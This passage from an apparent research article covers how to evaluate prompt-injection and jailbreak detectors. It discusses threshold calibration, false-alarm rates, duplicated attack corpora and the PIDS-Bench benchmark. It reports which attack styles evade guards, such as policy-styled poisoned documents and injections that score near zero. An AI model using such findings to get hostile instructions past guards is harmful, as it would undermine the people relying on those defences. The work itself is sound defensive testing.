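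### Fixing the threshold in advance

The tester then chooses a threshold that gives a low false-positive rate on harmless texts from the intended setting, and uses the same threshold for every group of attacks. The tester measures the actual false-positive rate on a second set of harmless texts from that setting.

A threshold set on harmless texts can be very misleading if they come from a different source than the texts the guard will screen. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in the internal activity of the language model they protect. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it was protecting. The small size of the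 calibration set, 200 prompts, didn't explain this, because calibrating on an equally small set of real users' prompts gave a lower rate.

Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3% and 6%. But with Llama-2 as the protected model, its average detection rate across twelve types of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Reporting the 96.5% detection rate with the intended 5% false-positive rate would have been misleading, because the thresholds that produced that detection rate wrongly flagged more than 5% of real users' prompts.

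AUROC didn't reveal these failures. For one type of jailbreak, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama-3 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of attacks of the same type when its false-positive rate was 5.4%, and all of them when the rate was 7.6%. Because a small change in the threshold can change detection this much, the tester should also report results at a few other thresholds, chosen before the test.

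Verifying a low false-positive rate takes many harmless texts. To bring the Wilson upper bound for a guard that raises no false alarms down to a rate $u$, again with $z=1.96$, the tester needs

$$n=z^2\left(\frac1u-1\right)$$

harmless texts, which is about 380 for a rate of 1% and 3,840 for 0.1%. The 90 genuine documents in Ahad and colleagues' store could have established a bound of only 4%, even if the guards had flagged none of them.

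### When a lower threshold doesn't help

Lowering the threshold of a guard that misses many attacks works only if the missed attacks score higher than most harmless texts, and in Biswas's tests they often didn't. The attacks that the three trained detectors missed scored only about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged a great many harmless documents.

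The original thresholds, chosen to flag 1% of harmless direct prompts, were already too low for all three detectors when they screened documents. Biswas therefore also tried thresholds that flagged about 1% of the harmless documents. All three had to be higher than the originals, so detection of the hijacked documents fell further:

| Detector | Original threshold | Hijacked documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Hijacked documents caught |
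|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.028 | 30.7% | 39.7% | 1.000 | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.004 | 30.7% | 14.5% | 0.013 | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.021 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.059 | 0.0% |

Truncation doesn't explain the misses. Biswas found that the longest of these texts had 206 tokens, below the detectors' limit of 512.

Sending borderline cases to a person, another common remedy, also doesn't catch confident misses. An attack that scores 0.003 looks no more doubtful than an ordinary email, so nobody would review it.

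A lower threshold would have helped the Qwen judge in the same study, because its scores still separated most hijacked documents from harmless ones. A tester can't distinguish these two situations from the verdicts alone, so the results should include the scores, or the probabilities behind the answer if the guard answers in words.

### Reporting each source separately

Suppose a guard catches every attack from a published attack corpus and no policy-styled documents. On a test set with 900 corpus attacks and 100 policy-styled documents, its overall detection rate is

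$$0.9\times100\%+0.1\times0\%=90\%$$

If 20% of the attacks in real use resemble the corpus and 80% are policy-styled, the same guard catches

$$0.2\times100\%+0.8\times0\%=20\%$$

The 90% overall detection rate depends on how many texts of each kind the tester collected. Reporting separate rates, 100% for corpus attacks and 0% for policy-styled documents, would show the classifier inversion, and operators could combine them using their own estimate of the mix. If the texts are independent, the 95% intervals for the detection rate are 99.6% or higher for corpus attacks and 3.7% or lower for policy-styled documents. Repeated verdicts on one document count as one observation, and documents from one template should be treated as a cluster when calculating the intervals.

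Tests should also report false-positive rates separately for each kind of text. The most sensitive of Fomin's judge prompts flagged 18.9% of harmless texts overall but 91.1% of harmless BIPIA emails. The overall rate would be a poor guide for a company that wants to screen its email.

The tester should also convert these rates into the number of alerts someone will have to read. If a store receives 10,000 documents and ten of them are poisoned, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms. Even if the guard catches all ten, only about one in eleven alerts is correct. If eight of the ten are policy-styled and the guard misses them, only two of about 102 alerts are correct. A guard that catches all ten would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alerts to be correct.

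Shire and Kim made a similar calculation for their DeBERTa classifier, which performed almost perfectly on ordinary test data. With one attack per 99 harmless texts, 43% of its alerts would be correct, but only 7% would be with one attack per 999.

### Checking that the missed attacks work

A missed attack matters only if it would have affected the agent. The tester should run every attack, including the ones the guard catches, on the agent that the guard will protect, and repeat each run without the attack as a baseline.

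Biswas did this with two small Qwen models. 41% of the injections worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one, after subtracting how often the models behaved the same way without an attack. The attacks that the detectors missed weren't noticeably weaker than those they caught. For example, 44% of the attacks missed by the larger Prompt Guard 2 worked on the larger Qwen model, compared with 37% of those it caught, and the 95% intervals overlap. Of the attacks that worked, 53% to 68% had passed the detector, depending on the target model and on whether the detector was the larger Prompt Guard 2 or ProtectAI v2.

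Whether an attack worked depended heavily on its type. In a smaller sample run on the smaller Qwen model, all 13 instructions to reply in emoji worked, but only one of 13 instructions to reverse the text did. A guard that misses every attack of both types has the same detection rate on each, but the emoji attacks cause nearly all the resulting failures. A separate detection rate for the attacks that work is therefore worth reporting. The tester should decide which attacks work without looking at the guard's verdicts, because knowing them would make it easy to find excuses for removing the attacks the guard missed.

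### PIDS-Bench as a worked example

*PIDS-Bench* follows several of these steps. It has a main collection of 35,000 texts and five more test sets, all fixed so that other researchers can repeat the tests. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the main collection and tested four released guards.

Their most useful design choice is to separate a change of subject from a change of format. The subject set contains medical, legal and financial texts and code, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts in each area. For the format set, they changed each of 333 attacks and 333 harmless texts in three ways. They wrapped the text in JSON (a data format common in tool outputs), padded it with other text, or put a passage resembling a system prompt before it.

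Here are the results for six of the seven detectors, at a threshold of 0.5 where the detector gives a score:

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | F1, new subjects | Harmless security texts flagged | Harmless texts in new formats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained for the study | 0.988 | 0.960 | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| DistilBERT, trained for the study | 0.983 | 0.889 | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Word-based model, trained for the study | 0.966 | 0.951 | 40.9% | 79.2% |
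| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 0.910 | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 0.190 | 15.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 0.792 | 18.0% | 22.2% |

The three detectors that scored best on the ordinary test raised the most false alarms in the last two columns, which the ordinary test alone would not have shown.

On the subject set, DistilBERT failed in two opposite ways. It caught only 43.5% of the attacks in code, compared with at least 99% in the other three areas. In the legal area it caught nearly every attack but also flagged about 25% of the harmless texts, although this figure varied widely between training runs. An operator can't tell from the combined F1 of 0.889 whether to expect missed attacks or blocked legitimate work.

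The harmless texts in the format test came from the security texts, which DeBERTa already flagged 38.3% of the time. That rate is a fairer baseline than the 1.2% it flagged among ordinary harmless texts, and the new formats roughly doubled it. The false-alarm rate was 71.9% for JSON, 79.6% for padding and 91.8% for the system-prompt passage. The JSON result is a concern for anyone who plans to screen tool outputs.

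Each detector keeps the same threshold across all the test sets, but the seven detectors don't have the same false-positive rate. Shire and Kim also chose thresholds for their own detectors on separate validation data. The best threshold for DeBERTa ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. This is partly why the main comparison uses 0.5. Shire and Kim compare rates only within each group of detectors, because differences between groups may come from the choice of threshold.

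They also tried every threshold for their own detectors to see whether a different one would solve the problem. Among thresholds that kept DeBERTa's F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest false-positive rate on security texts from public collections was still 22.6% on average. About a third of the harmless security texts had scores above 0.9, which is not borderline.

GPT-4o mini wrote all the attacks in the subject set, while the harmless texts came from existing medical, legal, financial and code collections. A detector could do well by recognising GPT-4o mini's style, so the F1 scores for new subjects may be too high. Matched controls would fix this weakness.

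The benchmark also contains only single prompts in English. About a quarter of its main attacks use false context instead of an explicit override, but none of its test sets consists of poisoned company rules with genuine rules as controls. A guard could do well on every part of *PIDS-Bench* and still let through all seventy of Ahad and colleagues' documents. To test for that, someone would have to add such a set and report its results separately.

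### Why a large corpus can be a small test

An attack corpus may contain thousands of texts but only a few different attacks. Suppose 950 of its 1,000 texts are rewordings of one attack, and the other 50 are all different. A guard that detects only the repeated attack scores 95% but detects one of 51 distinct attacks (2%). The usual confidence interval makes the score more misleading, because it is calculated as if the 1,000 texts were independent and is therefore very narrow.

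Duplication of this kind is common. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), over 45% of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, consists of near-identical texts at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of its texts are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school math problems. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They found only 4,663 reusable attack templates, not counting those from one large competition, which they left out because its near-duplicates would have dominated any count.

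Automated attack tools can produce the same problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a study by a team from three universities (Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH). They ran two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks, retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks, and then tried three attacks that neither version had seen:

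| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the tool succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of the three new attacks | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence, and the same happened in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They attribute this at least partly to tools that find one successful trick and keep rewording it. Both tools check for variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

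The evidence from the 40 tasks is modest. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the difference between 19 and 11, and the researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. They also retrained an agent's model rather than a guard. But the comparison shows that the number of attacks in a collection is a poor guide to how many different attacks it covers.

The same distinction affects how well a guard appears to work. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison of three defences in which a detector called PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate the most. But PI-Guard eliminated only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while another defence eliminated 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that still worked.

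A tester can handle duplicates by grouping texts that share a template or method and reporting the detection rate for each group. If a single figure is necessary, averaging the group rates prevents one repeated attack from dominating it. The tester should report the number of groups alongside the number of texts.

### What a score on a shared corpus is good for

Shared attack corpora are still useful. They are easy to run, and the thousands of blunt override commands on the public web show that attackers keep using old methods. A guard that can't catch those has a serious problem, regardless of how it handles policy-styled documents.

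Shared corpora are especially good for regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose the old version of a guard catches 950 of 1,000 corpus attacks and the new version catches 930. Because both versions screened the same texts, the developer can count how many results changed in each direction. If the new version catches five attacks that the old one missed and misses 25 that the old one caught, chance is an unlikely explanation ($p\approx0.0003$, again assuming independent texts). The developer can then examine those 25 attacks. For this purpose it doesn't matter much whether the corpus resembles current attacks, as long as it stays the same and the guard's false-positive rate hasn't changed.

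Public tests also let buyers compare products from different developers. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of a common platform makes it hard to compare defences reliably or judge how well they generalise. If every developer tested on private data, comparison would be even harder. Private tests are also harder for other researchers to check, and this applies to the seventy policy-styled documents while they remain unpublished.

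A test is little use for comparing systems that all get nearly full marks. All four guards caught all ten of the older-style memory attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, though those test models rather than guards.

A corpus score therefore supports only the narrow claim that a particular version of a guard, at a stated threshold and false-positive rate on named controls, caught, for example, 95% of a particular version of a corpus. A low score is good evidence of a weakness, provided the attacks work and are ones the guard is meant to catch. A high score doesn't establish a detection rate for kinds of attack the corpus leaves out, so a vendor advertising protection against poisoned company documents has to test the guard on them.
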